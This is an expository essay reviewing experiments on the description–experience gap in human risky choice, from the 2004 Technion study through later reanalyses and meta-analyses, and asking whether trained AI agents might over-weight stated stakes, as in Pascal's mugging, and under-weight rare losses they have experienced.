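# The description–experience gap in human risky choice as a model for trained agents

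## How rare events are weighted and how a trained model learns of them

The description–experience gap is a finding from the psychology of risky choice. When people read the odds of a gamble (a "decision from description"), they tend to choose as if an unlikely outcome counted for more than its probability warrants. When they instead see the gamble's outcomes one at a time (a "decision from experience"), they tend to choose as if the unlikely outcome counted for less. The best-known demonstration is *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues, 2004), in which some people read descriptions of six gambles and others sampled them. The paper counted an outcome as rare if its probability was 0.2 or less.

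A trained agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from a hand-written rule for maximizing utility. It can learn about unlikely outcomes both from descriptions and from results. If the human pattern carried over, a sentence about enormous stakes might easily influence the agent's choices, while a rare disaster in its own record might barely change them. This is so far a conjecture by analogy, and testing it requires some decision theory and a careful definition of experience.

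### Expected value, expected utility and decision weights

A ticket that gives a 10% chance of $50 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $5, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability (0.1 × $50 + 0.9 × $0). *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) traces the idea to letters about gambling that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in the mid-1600s. Daniel Bernoulli revised the idea in 1738 because it did not fit how people behaved towards one famous lottery.

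Bernoulli's revision, now called expected utility, replaces the dollars with a measure of how much they are worth to the person. Suppose that worth grows with the square root of money. The ticket's expected utility is then 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71, which is also the utility of 50 cents in cash, so this person should sell the ticket for anything above 50 cents. Other utility functions give other prices, but under all of them, doubling the chance of the prize doubles what it adds to expected utility.

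In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported what 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford would accept in place of such tickets. The median price for this one was $9. A utility function that flattens as money grows cannot produce that figure, since it always puts the price below $5. The explanation that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) give in *Advances in Prospect Theory* lies in the probabilities. Prospect theory, which they had first published in 1979, multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a ticket with one prize and otherwise nothing, the 1992 version sets the weight of the prize at

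w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where p is the probability and g is a number that researchers estimate from choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate for gains was 0.61.

At p = 0.1, the numerator is 0.1^0.61, about 0.245. Adding 0.9^0.61, about 0.938, gives 1.183, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.318. The weight is 0.245 / 1.318, or about 0.19, nearly twice the probability. At p = 0.01, the same steps give a weight of about 0.055, more than five times the probability. Likely outcomes are underweighted, so a 90% chance gets a weight of about 0.71. For losses, the estimate of g is 0.69, which gives weights of about 0.17 at p = 0.1 and 0.04 at p = 0.01.

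The curve is only a rough summary near its ends. Tversky and Kahneman describe the fit as reasonably good for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the figure for 0.01 lies outside that range, and much smaller probabilities would need separate evidence. The ratio of price to expected value also varies in their data. The median price for a 1% chance of $200 was $10, five times its expected value. For a 1% chance of $400 it was $12, three times the expected value, and for a 10% chance of $200 it was $20, equal to the expected value.

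Tversky and Kahneman inferred the weights from students' choices between gambles and sure amounts. A computer displayed each gamble and its expected value beside seven sure amounts, and the student marked a preference between the gamble and each amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, narrowed the range. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused as the gamble's price, then fitted a curve to these prices to estimate the weights.

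Overweighting and underweighting therefore describe choices. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, insist on the words "as if" for this reason. A student who priced the ticket at $9 could see on the screen that the chance was one in ten. A language model may likewise give the right probability when asked and still choose as though it were higher or lower. Anything else that influences the choice, such as a tendency to pick the first option, will also affect the estimated weight unless the experimenter controls for it.

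### Learning the odds from outcomes

Most experiments on decisions from experience use two buttons on a computer screen. Each button stands for a gamble whose outcomes and odds the participant does not know, and each press draws one outcome from it. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews three versions of this design.

With free sampling, participants press either button as often as they like, at no cost, and then make one choice that counts. They tend to stop early, with the median number of draws per problem typically between 11 and 19 across studies. Over 15 draws, an outcome with a probability of 0.1 has about a one in five chance of never appearing, so some participants choose without knowing that it exists.

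With partial feedback, every press pays, and the screen shows only the payoff of the button pressed. Participants who want to earn well face a dilemma, because they learn nothing about the other button when they press the one that looks better. A single bad draw can lead someone to never press a button again. With full feedback, every press still pays, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid. This removes the dilemma, and over a hundred rounds a participant sees a hundred outcomes of each gamble.

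Rare events had less influence than their probabilities warranted in all three versions of the experiment. Too few draws can explain part of this under free sampling, but not under full feedback, where Hertwig and Erev report that the effect lasts even after a hundred trials. Anyone comparing people with a trained agent therefore has to specify which version they are relying on, because an agent that resembles people in one version may not resemble them in another.

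### Pascal's mugging

The worry about claims of enormous stakes has a separate origin in philosophy. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, on refusal, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers; even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with an offer. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for a wallet holding 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, calculates an expected return of 100 happy days for a wallet worth one, and hands it over.

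The trick works on agents that compute expected utility because the mugger chooses the size of the reward, which the agent multiplies by its probability. Naming a larger reward takes only a few more symbols, and the probability that the agent assigns need not fall as fast as the reward rises. Yudkowsky was considering a machine that gives a hypothesis a higher starting probability the more briefly a program can state it, and a short program can specify 3^^^^3. Unless the tiny probabilities for and against paying cancelled exactly, any remaining difference would decide everything such a machine did. Most people would ignore the mugger, but a program that only carries out the calculation has no reflex to do so.

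One assumption of the argument is that the agent's utility has no upper limit, as Bostrom's Pascal says of his own. If an agent's utility is limited, so is the amount a mugger can offer it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates of expected utility.

In Pascal's mugging, Pascal takes the probability of one in 10 quadrillion at face value and loses his wallet by following expected utility, whereas a person who prices a $5 ticket at $9 departs from expected utility by overweighting a small probability. A trained agent might do either or neither. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) points out that large language models are not explicitly designed to maximize expected payoff and do not necessarily behave like humans. Their behavior results from next-word prediction, instruction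 tuning, training on human preferences and training in mathematical reasoning, and the combined effect on risky choice is hard to predict.

### Four routes to a trained model

A language model can learn of a rare event from its training text, which includes accident reports, insurance tables, warnings and novels. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts this text better. How often an event appears in the text depends on how often people write about it, and newspapers cover plane crashes far more than safe landings.

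A model learns the odds of a rare event most directly when the prompt states them. Ge and colleagues use options such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of $0. They based their gambles on the classic ones but changed them to lower the risk that a model would answer from memory.

An outcome history, a list of past payoffs placed in the prompt, carries similar information without any odds. In the same study, a model might see 20 past payoffs, 15 of them $100 and 5 of them $0, and then choose. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had models build up the history through play. The models chose between two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after each choice, as people do under full feedback. Earlier rounds were either kept as messages in a running chat or repeated in full as a list in each new prompt.

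Finally, a model can learn through rewards that change its parameters. The model acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward usually reflects only the action taken, as in partial feedback. The model need not keep a record of past payoffs. Without one, a rare loss affects later behavior only through the change it made to the parameters, which later rewards can undo.

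The definitions do not fully support treating stated odds as description and the outcome history as experience, so predictions cannot simply be taken from the human results. *Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines description as a full or partial summary in symbols, and experience as an understanding reached by interacting with the environment. Stated odds fit the definition of description, and reward training comes fairly close to experience, but the other two routes are harder to classify.

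Training text is description, because it consists of symbols that somebody wrote. But next-word prediction consists of learning the statistical regularities of natural language, which Hertwig and colleagues give as an example of something that is hard to avoid learning from experience. An outcome history also consists of symbols, and a model that only reads one compiled by an experimenter has not interacted with anything. Ge and colleagues call the difference they measure the description–history gap and describe it as an analogue of the human gap, though they sometimes write that a model reading such a list decides from experience. The models in Horowitz and Plonsky's study did interact, but their parameters stayed fixed throughout, and they received a complete record of past outcomes before every choice, which no human participant does.

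| Route | States the odds? | Shows separate outcomes? | Outcomes follow the model's own choices? | Changes the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text read in training | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Odds stated in a prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outcome history in a prompt | No | Yes | Only if the model plays the rounds | No |
| Rewards in training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In human experiments, these features tend to change together. A person who moves from reading odds to pressing buttons loses the stated probability, starts to act, sees outcomes in sequence and has to rely on memory. Any of these changes might cause the gap, and psychologists still dispute how much each contributes. Hertwig and colleagues treat description and experience as the ends of a continuum, and Hertwig and Wulff list what should count as personal experience among the open questions even for people.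 Classifying a route as description or experience therefore assumes that it shares whichever feature causes the gap in humans. Experimenters can test that assumption by changing one feature of the model's situation at a time.

### Two predictions

The hypothesis that trained agents are easy to move with words and slow to learn from rare disasters contains two claims:

1. The agent over-responds to stake claims. A statement that something very good or very bad depends on what it does shifts its choices further than the chance of the statement being true warrants.
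2. The agent under-responds to rare outcomes it has met. After a large, infrequent loss has appeared in its record, it goes on choosing as if that loss counted for less than its frequency warrants.

Either prediction can be true without the other, and evidence for one does not count towards the other. Suppose a shortcut gains an agent 1 point in 99 runs out of 100 and loses it 200 points in the remaining run. The expected value is 0.99 − 2, or about −1 point per run. An agent that keeps taking the shortcut after seeing the loss at that rate fits the prediction about rare outcomes, but it may ignore muggers. Another agent might drop the shortcut at once but hand over its money to any mugger who names a large enough number.

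The words "it has met" exclude cases where the agent has never met the rare event. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if a vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, a physician would have to give 23,024 injections to have a 99% chance of seeing a seizure. A physician who has given 500 and sees no danger may be using the available record well. Human studies usually measure underweighting against the true probability, so they count both unrepresentative samples and poor use of representative ones as underweighting. A trained agent's developer can often tell the two apart by reading the log.

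The human evidence applies less directly to stake claims than to the choices studied in the laboratory. People overweight rare events in experiments that state the probability, and a stake claim usually states none. Bostrom's mugger, for example, asks Pascal for the odds instead of giving them. Wulff and colleagues class choices from such incomplete descriptions as choices under uncertainty or ambiguity, rather than under risk, where the odds are known. Laboratory participants also have little reason to think the experimenter is lying about the probability, whereas a mugger's listener mainly has to judge whether the mugger is honest.

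Another mechanism could still have an effect in the predicted direction. Hertwig and Wulff note that a bare warning about second-hand smoke gives no probability, but that people judge the danger more likely once someone breaks it down into asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease. Vivid detail would then raise the estimated probability before any weighting takes place. Bostrom's mugger, who describes the orphans, may benefit from this. This effect is different from the one the weighting function describes, and a model could show either alone.

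It is also hard to show that an agent over-responds when the odds are missing. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), almost any choice between options described only in words can pass as rational, and standard models of choice that cannot process text give no clear prediction. When the odds are stated, as in a 10% chance of $50, anyone can compute the expected value of $5 and compare the choice with it. A stake claim gives no odds, so the experimenter has to supply a benchmark, such as the agent's own estimate of how likely the claim is or its choice in the same situation without the claim.

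## The 2004 experiment: six gambles described to some people and sampled by others

In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev reported that people who repeatedly pressed one of two buttons, with a payoff each time, chose as if rare events counted for too little. Unlike someone who reads about a gamble and picks once, these people learned the odds by watching outcomes and made the same choice many times. The experiment in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* kept the buttons but removed the repeated choices, so any remaining difference in what people chose would have to come from how they learned the odds.

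The participants were 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them, the description group, read the odds on a computer screen. The other half, the experience group, saw two buttons and could sample from them freely. The experimenters encouraged these students to keep sampling until they felt confident enough to choose. Each student worked on three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. At the end, everyone played out the gambles they had chosen and received 2 cents a point, plus $4.50 for turning up. The largest prize, 32 points, was worth 64 cents. The two options in a problem never differed in expected value by more than 0.2 points, or 0.4 cents.

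| Problem | Option with higher expected value | Other option | Rare event | Description group choosing the higher | Experience group choosing the higher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for sure | 0 (0.2) | 36% | 88% | +52 |
| 2 | 4 with probability 0.2 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 4 (0.2) | 64% | 44% | −20 |
| 3 | −3 for sure | −32 with probability 0.1 | −32 (0.1) | 64% | 28% | −36 |
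| 4 | −3 for sure | −4 with probability 0.8 | 0 (0.2) | 28% | 56% | +28 |
| 5 | 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for sure | 32 (0.1) | 48% | 20% | −28 |
| 6 | 32 with probability 0.025 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 32 (0.025) | 64% | 12% | −52 |

Any remaining probability in an option gives 0 points. The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points in absolute terms. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second, and in all six it was in the direction expected if the experience group gave the rare event less weight. The experience group's percentages closely followed those that Barron and Erev had found with repeated choices (a correlation of 0.93), which suggests that repetition did not cause the difference between the groups.

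Neither group was good at finding the better option. Averaged over the six problems, the description group chose it 51% of the time and the experience group 41%.

Hau, Pleskac, Kiefer and colleagues (2008) tested the same six problems on a different student population in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice: The Role of Sample Size and Experienced Probabilities*. In Basel, 44 psychology students sampled the gambles, while 110 students online read the odds. All six differences were in the same direction as before and averaged 27 points. This time the fourth problem was the one without a significant difference.

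### From choices to weights

A choice can reveal how much weight a person gives an outcome. If a person in problem 1 values points at face value and gives the 0 a weight of w and the 4 a weight of 1 − w, the gamble seems worth 4 × (1 − w) points, which is more than the sure 3 when w is below 0.25. The true probability of the 0 is 0.2, so a person who weighted it accurately would gamble. In the description group, 64% took the sure 3, as if they gave the 0 a weight above 0.25. In the experience group, 88% gambled, as if they gave it a weight below 0.25.

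Problem 3 offers a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 0.1 chance of losing 32. If a person gives the −32 a weight of w, the gamble feels like a loss of 32 × w points, which is worse than the sure loss when w is above 3/32, or about 0.094. Accurate weighting, at 0.1, therefore favours the sure loss. In the description group 64% chose the sure loss, while 72% of the experience group chose the gamble, as if they gave the −32 a weight below 0.094.

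The percentages show how many people fell on each side of these thresholds, but not how far from them. In problem 1, a person who weighted the 0 accurately would have chosen with the majority of the experience group, so that majority is not by itself evidence of underweighting. In problem 3, accurate weighting fits the choice of the description group's majority. The threshold there, 0.094, is so close to the actual probability of 0.1 that slightly underweighting the −32 is enough to reverse the choice.

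Most of the experience group turned down a 10% chance of 32 points for a sure 3, but someone who weights probabilities accurately might do the same if the 32nd point is worth less to them than the first. Comparing problems 1 and 2 avoids this ambiguity. Problem 2 divides both chances of winning in problem 1 by four, from 0.8 to 0.2 and from 1 to 0.25. Under expected utility theory, this divides the value of both options by four, which can't change which is larger, whatever the points are worth to the person. Someone who prefers the 4-point option in one problem should therefore prefer it in the other.

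Both groups departed from this pattern, but in opposite directions. From problem 1 to problem 2, the share choosing the 4-point option rose from 36% to 64% in the description group and fell from 88% to 44% in the experience group. In *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, a later chapter on the same data, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues interpret the rise as overweighting and the fall as underweighting. The underweighting interpretation assumes that the experience group was choosing between the gambles in the table, but many people in that group had seen samples that were quite different from those gambles.

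### What the samplers had seen

Participants drew a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In problem 5, the median participant drew seven times from the button that paid 32 points one time in ten, and 18 of the 25 participants never saw the 32 (the later chapter gives 17). If everyone had drawn exactly seven times, about 12 would have missed it, since 0.9^7 is 0.48.

Small samples also distort the picture for people who do see the rare event. The chance of seeing an outcome of probability p exactly k times in n draws is

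n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

In 20 draws, a person sees an outcome with a probability of 0.1 twice on average. The chance of not seeing it at all is 0.9^20, or 0.122. The chance of seeing it once is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19, or 0.270, and the chance of seeing it exactly twice is 0.285. Of 1,000 people, about 392 see the outcome too rarely, 285 see it at the right rate and 323 see it too often. More people see it too rarely than too often, but the average is still two because some people see it more than four times, while nobody can see it fewer than zero times.

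In 78% of cases in the experiment, people saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Samples this short can rarely match the true probability. Someone who draws seven times when the event has a probability of 0.1 should see it 0.7 times on average, but in practice they either miss it entirely or see it in at least one of the seven draws, which is more often than its probability implies.

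People chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 74% of the time. When the rare event was good, 23% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that offered it, compared with 58% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. When the rare event was bad, 92% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that carried the risk, compared with 50% of the others.

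The order of the draws seemed to matter too. When the experimenters split each person's draws from a button into two halves, the averages from the second half predicted 75% of choices and those from the first half only 59%. To explain this, the later chapter proposes that people keep a running value for each button and adjust it after every draw:

new value = (1 − w) × old value + w × value of the latest outcome, with w = (1/t)^φ

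Here t is the number of draws from that button so far, and φ is a number fitted to the choices. If φ is 1, every draw has equal weight. The best fit was 0.29, which favours recent draws heavily. After eight draws, the last has a weight of 0.55 and the fourth about 0.02, so a disaster on the fourth draw would count for very little. Equal weighting would give each draw 0.125.

Six group percentages are limited evidence for all of that, and the model's prediction for one of them, problem 1, is far off. According to Hertwig and Erev, later studies found little or no effect of recency. The evidence for an effect of short samples is much stronger, and that effect alone might explain the result.

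### Fox and Hadar's reanalysis

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, pursued this possibility by pointing out that an event can lose influence at several stages. A person may see it less often than its probability implies, misjudge how often they saw it, or judge that correctly and still give it too little weight when choosing. The first of these is sampling error, which is statistical and needs no psychological explanation. Only the last would contradict prospect theory, which is about how people weight the probabilities they believe in.

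Their example is problem 6, where one button pays 32 points with probability 0.025 and the other pays 3 with probability 0.25. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will see only zeros from the first and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. To about 73 people, the choice will therefore look like one between nothing and a chance of 3 points. If they choose the second button, the 2004 analysis counts them as underweighting the 32, although they don't know it exists.

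Fox and Hadar obtained the original data from Barron and asked which option prospect theory would favour for each person. They used the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, including a value function that raises a gain to the power 0.88. In problem 5, this makes 32 points worth about 21.1 and 3 points worth about 2.6. Someone who reads that the chance of winning 32 is 0.1 gives it a weight of about 0.19. The gamble is then worth about 3.9, more than the 2.6 for the sure 3, so prospect theory favours the gamble. For someone who has seen seven zeros in a row, the gamble is worth 0, so the same theory favours the sure 3.

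When Fox and Hadar applied the theory using the true probabilities, it matched only 27% of the experience group's choices. When they used the frequencies each person had seen, it matched 69%, slightly more than the 63% it matched in the description group. The match improved in every problem, though only from 44% to 52% in problem 4. Hau and colleagues repeated the calculation and got 67%.

This left open whether people misjudge what they have seen. Fox and Hadar therefore repeated the sampling procedure with 46 students at Ben Gurion University, who also recalled the possible outcomes and estimated the probability of each. If the students had partly forgotten the rare events, their estimates for those events would have been low. The estimates were good, with a median correlation of 0.97 between judged and seen probabilities. Fox and Hadar note that the wide range of probabilities may inflate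 this figure, but the correlation was still 0.84 for the low-probability gambles alone. The typical error was 0.06, which is small relative to a probability of 0.8 but rather large relative to one of 0.025. Prospect theory matched 63% of choices when applied to the judged probabilities, whereas 60% of choices went against it when it was applied to the true ones.

Hertwig and colleagues ended their 2004 paper by calling for two theories of risky choice, one for each way of learning the odds. Fox and Hadar concluded that the call was premature. In their view, prospect theory covers both cases, and the open questions are what people search for and when they stop searching.

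They are right that the 2004 choices do not establish a second way of weighting. It is less clear whether those choices support the first. Picking the button with the better average in one's sample accounts for 74% of choices, more than prospect theory does, without any overweighting.

Many of the matches are also easy to predict. The later chapter's counts for each problem add up to 66 of 150 cases (44%) in which the person never saw the rare event. In 64 of those 66, the person chose as though the event did not exist. Any theory that starts from what people saw would predict that, so these cases can't show whether people overweight or underweight rare events.

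The other 84 cases, in which people had seen the rare event, are more informative. If these people overweighted the event, they should mostly have avoided bad rare events and gambled on good ones. They did so in 38 cases, or 45%, compared with 63% in the description group. But some of them had still seen the event less often than its probability implied. In the 33 cases where people had seen it at least as often as that, they did so 55% of the time. Chance could explain the difference between 55% and 63%, but 33 choices are too few to rule out a real one. Experiments that removed sampling error by design were needed to settle the question, and a smaller gap persisted in the studies that Wulff and colleagues pooled.

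### An unseen event and a discounted one

The 2004 analysis applies the same label to a person who never saw the payoff of 32 and a person who saw it but gave it little weight. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) observe in *Sample decisions with description and experience* that in most such experiments people can learn of the possible outcomes only by sampling, so those who never draw a rare outcome have no reason to allow for it.

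Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, tested what happens when such people learn that the outcome exists. They had 111 UCLA students draw ten times from each button in the six problems and then choose. When choosing, some students saw button labels that listed only the outcomes they had drawn, while others saw labels that listed every possible outcome, without probabilities. The table shows how many people chose as though the rare outcome mattered, in the three problems where many had not drawn it.

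| Choice | Never drew the outcome, label did not list it | Never drew the outcome, label listed it | Drew the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a sure loss of 3 to avoid a 0.1 chance of losing 32 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 48 of 69 (70%) |
| Gave up a sure 3 for a 0.1 chance of 32 | 1 of 22 (5%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Gave up a 0.25 chance of 3 for a 0.025 chance of 32 | 4 of 42 (10%) | 23 of 34 (68%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

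Hadar and Fox conclude that listing an outcome gave it as much impact as drawing it. The pooled counts fall slightly short of this in every row, but the increase from the first column to the second is very large given that the label states no odds. The choices were hypothetical, which may have made gambling easier.

The students who responded to the label may have been reasonable, because ten zeros in a row do not rule out a prize that comes up one time in ten. Klingebiel and Zhu calculate what someone who starts out treating every probability as equally likely can infer from a sample. For a person who has drawn ten zeros and knows that 32 is possible, their method gives an average estimate of 1/12 for its probability. The gamble is then worth about 2.7 points, a little less than the sure 3. A person who drew the same zeros without seeing the label would not know that 32 was possible, and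 so could not estimate its probability.

The experiment is also evidence against the running-value model. About half of the students drew symbols, such as a star or a circle, and learned only afterwards how much each symbol paid. They chose much like the others, although they had no payoffs to average while sampling.

The 2006 chapter suggests that merely presenting a possibility makes it seem truer and weightier, which might explain why people overweight rare outcomes that are described in words. The phrase "32 with probability .1; 0 otherwise" gives the two outcomes nearly equal prominence, although one is nine times as likely as the other. If the suggestion is right, people should overweight the prize less when the description is a row of nine zeros and one 32, which shows how rare the prize is. The chapter does not test this hypothesis.

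A trained agent can fail to allow for a disaster for either reason, and the right response depends on which it is. The shortcut described earlier loses an agent 200 points in one run out of 100. If 100 copies of the agent each try it 100 times, about 37 will never incur the loss and will record a steady gain of 1 point per run. About 37 more will incur it once and lose an average of about 1 point per run, and the rest will do worse. If half of the copies keep taking the shortcut, that figure alone doesn't show whether any of them discounts rare losses, because most of that half could be copies that never incurred the loss.

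More runs, or a record that includes someone else's accident, would give those copies the information they lack. This may do little for a copy that takes the shortcut even though its record already includes the loss. Developers could use the logs to sort the copies by the outcomes each one encountered, as the 2006 chapter did with its students.

Telling the agent that the loss is possible might also work, as it did for the students at UCLA. But those students had drawn ten zeros and took the experimenters' word that the 32 existed, with no way to check, so a false label would presumably have influenced them just as much. If an agent responded to labels in the same way, it would be easier to warn about disasters it had never experienced, but also easier to mislead with false claims about prizes.

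## What remains of the gap when people see the true frequencies

The 2004 experiment was too small to show whether people underweight rare events that they have seen. For a much larger meta-analysis, published in 2018, Wulff and colleagues asked the original researchers for the data from every study they could find in which people sampled gambles at no cost and then chose between them. They left out experiments in which every press pays. They collected 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 people, and 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 people.

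The gap was measured in two ways. Underweighting a rare event favours one option in each problem, such as the sure 3 in a choice between a sure 3 and a 0.1 chance of 32. The first measure is the share of the experience group that chose the favoured option, minus the share of the description group that did. The second uses prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, to predict a choice in each problem, and measures how much more often the prediction is right for the description group, who read the odds, than for the experience group.

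The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points on the first measure and 13.4 on the second. It was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets on the first measure and 29 of 35 on the second. Wulff and colleagues found a small asymmetry of the kind that unpublished null results can produce, but adjusting for it did not change the result.

### Safe and risky options

Both averages depend heavily on which problems the experimenters chose.

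| Choice | Probability of the rarest outcome | Gap on the first measure (points) | Gap on the prospect theory measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option or risky option | Up to 0.15 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Safe option or risky option | Above 0.15 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| Two risky options | Up to 0.15 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Two risky options | Above 0.15 | −2.7 | 2.0 |

When one option is safe, the gap averages about 20 points on either measure. When both options are risky, it averages 2.1 points on the first measure, which is hard to tell from zero, and 7.5 on the second. The gap also grows as the event gets rarer. Wulff and colleagues report this only for choices with a safe option, though the averages for two risky options also rise as the event gets rarer.

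Most studies used problems with a safe option, but those problems supplied only 28% of the choices in the averages. Two large studies supplied more than half of the choices between two risky options. The overall figure of 9.7 therefore depends as much on this particular mix of problems as on how people choose.

The gap is small when both options are risky, but people may still weight rare events differently in the two conditions. In the 2004 problem that offered a 0.2 chance of 4 or a 0.25 chance of 3, underweighting makes both options look worse, so its effects can cancel. By one criterion that Wulff and colleagues apply, 40% of the choices between two risky options could not have revealed a gap, compared with 13% of those with a safe option.

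### Equalizing what people see

The typical participant in these studies drew 20 times, and in 36% of cases did not see at least one possible outcome. Several research teams had tried to remove this sampling error. Some raised the stakes so that people would draw more, some required 100 draws, and some arranged the draws to match the true odds. Others used yoking, in which people in the description group read the frequencies that a particular sampler had seen.

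The eleven results that Wulff and colleagues list range from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8. This average is higher than the 9.7 found with sampling error present, probably because these studies relied mainly on problems with a safe option, for which the usual gap is about 20. Compared with 20, the gap shrinks by about a quarter, but some of the methods reduced sampling error without eliminating it, and others had side effects. Yoking, for example, can produce trivial choices. If a sampler has seen only zeros from one button and only threes from the other, the matching reader chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 3. Both take the 3, whatever weight they give to rare events. The gaps of 4.8 and 10 points in the two yoked studies may therefore be too low.

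Wulff and colleagues also searched their data for samples that happened to be accurate. They found 3,681 cases in which the frequency of the non-zero outcome was within 10% of its true probability, and a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough cases to examine. However, this criterion can allow large errors in the frequency of the rare outcome. If the non-zero outcome has a probability of 0.8, a sample qualifies when that outcome makes up anywhere from 72% to 88% of the draws, so someone who saw the rare 0 in 12% of draws instead of 20% would be counted as having seen an accurate sample.

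Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) avoided this problem by controlling the draws. In their second experiment, 197 people each worked on one problem. They drew 40 times from each button, and every outcome came up as often as its probability implied. Wulff and colleagues give the gap as 22.7 points, about as large as in ordinary free sampling. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the participants had no way of knowing that their samples were accurate, as Barron and Ursino (2013) point out in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

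That ignorance matters because a sample leaves doubt about the odds even when it matches them exactly. Suppose someone must choose between a sure 3 and a button that pays 32 with a probability of 0.1. They try the button 40 times and see the 32 four times. By Klingebiel and Zhu's method, which treats every probability as equally likely at the start, there is about a 34% chance that the true probability is below 3/32, which would make the sure 3 worth more on average. Someone who reads the odds knows that the button is worth more, at 3.2 on average.

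Barron and Ursino removed this doubt too. They told participants that each of two boxes held 100 balls and had them draw every ball, one at a time. The participants could keep a tally on paper, and most did. They then chose a box for a single draw that might pay real money.

The 121 participants, students in the Boston area, first made 13 choices between described gambles. From these choices, Barron and Ursino estimated the prize X at which each student would be indifferent between a 0.9 chance of $X and a 0.1 chance of $40. They did the same for a 0.8 chance of $X and a 0.2 chance of $20. Each student later chose one gamble from each pair, with X lowered by two cents. Students who read the odds chose the riskier gamble 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who drew the balls.

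This is good evidence of a gap without sampling error, but it does not establish underweighting. Someone who overweights the described 0.1 chance of $40 will demand a large X. With the 1992 weights and linear utility, X is about $10.50. The safer gamble then has an expected value of about $9.40, and the riskier one $4. A student who drew the balls and weighted the probabilities accurately would choose the safer gamble, as an underweighter would.

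This result is compatible with the small gap that Wulff and colleagues found between risky options, even though neither gamble in a pair was safe, because the effects of weighting do not cancel here. The rare event is winning $40 in one gamble and winning nothing in the other, so overweighting both makes the first gamble look better and the second look worse.

People might also misjudge the true frequencies after seeing them. In a second experiment by Barron and Ursino, 24 students chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 and a gamble that lost them 20 in 15 of 100 rounds. During the second half, they estimated the chance of the large loss at 27% on average, well above the true rate, yet they gambled 80% of the time. Szollosi, Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2019) re-examined this pattern in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* and concluded that people's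 beliefs are consistent with their choices but do not necessarily match the environment. If so, the apparent conflict between belief and choice may not require a separate theory of weighting.

### The order of the draws

In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each person's draws predicted choices better than the first half, which might mean that people forget early outcomes. Wulff and colleagues found the same pattern in the pooled data, but only when people chose when to stop drawing, and the difference was then about 5 points. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the two halves predicted choices equally well.

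Forgetting would produce the opposite result, since the fixed samples were longer on average and gave people more to forget. Wulff and colleagues suggest that the stopping decision itself may create the effect. Someone who stops as soon as one button looks clearly better will tend to end on draws that favour it, so the last draws will match the choice even if the person remembers every draw. They add that stopping this way cannot by itself make people underweight rare events.

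### Four causes in one experiment

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate four possible causes of the gap with 198 participants in Nottingham. The participants compared gambles with sure amounts of money. All of them knew the prizes, and the researchers assigned each person to one of five conditions:

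- Description: participants read the percentage of cards of each colour in a deck, where the colour decided the prize.
- Full deck with a record: they turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a list of the cards in front of them when they chose.
- Full deck without a record: the same, but with no list.
- Full deck, unannounced: they had the list but did not know that it covered the whole deck.
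- Partial sample: they saw only 18 cards, so the frequencies could not match the true odds.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the format in which people learn the odds. Removing the list tests memory, and not telling people that the deck is complete tests how they respond to unknown odds. The last two conditions differ only in sampling error.

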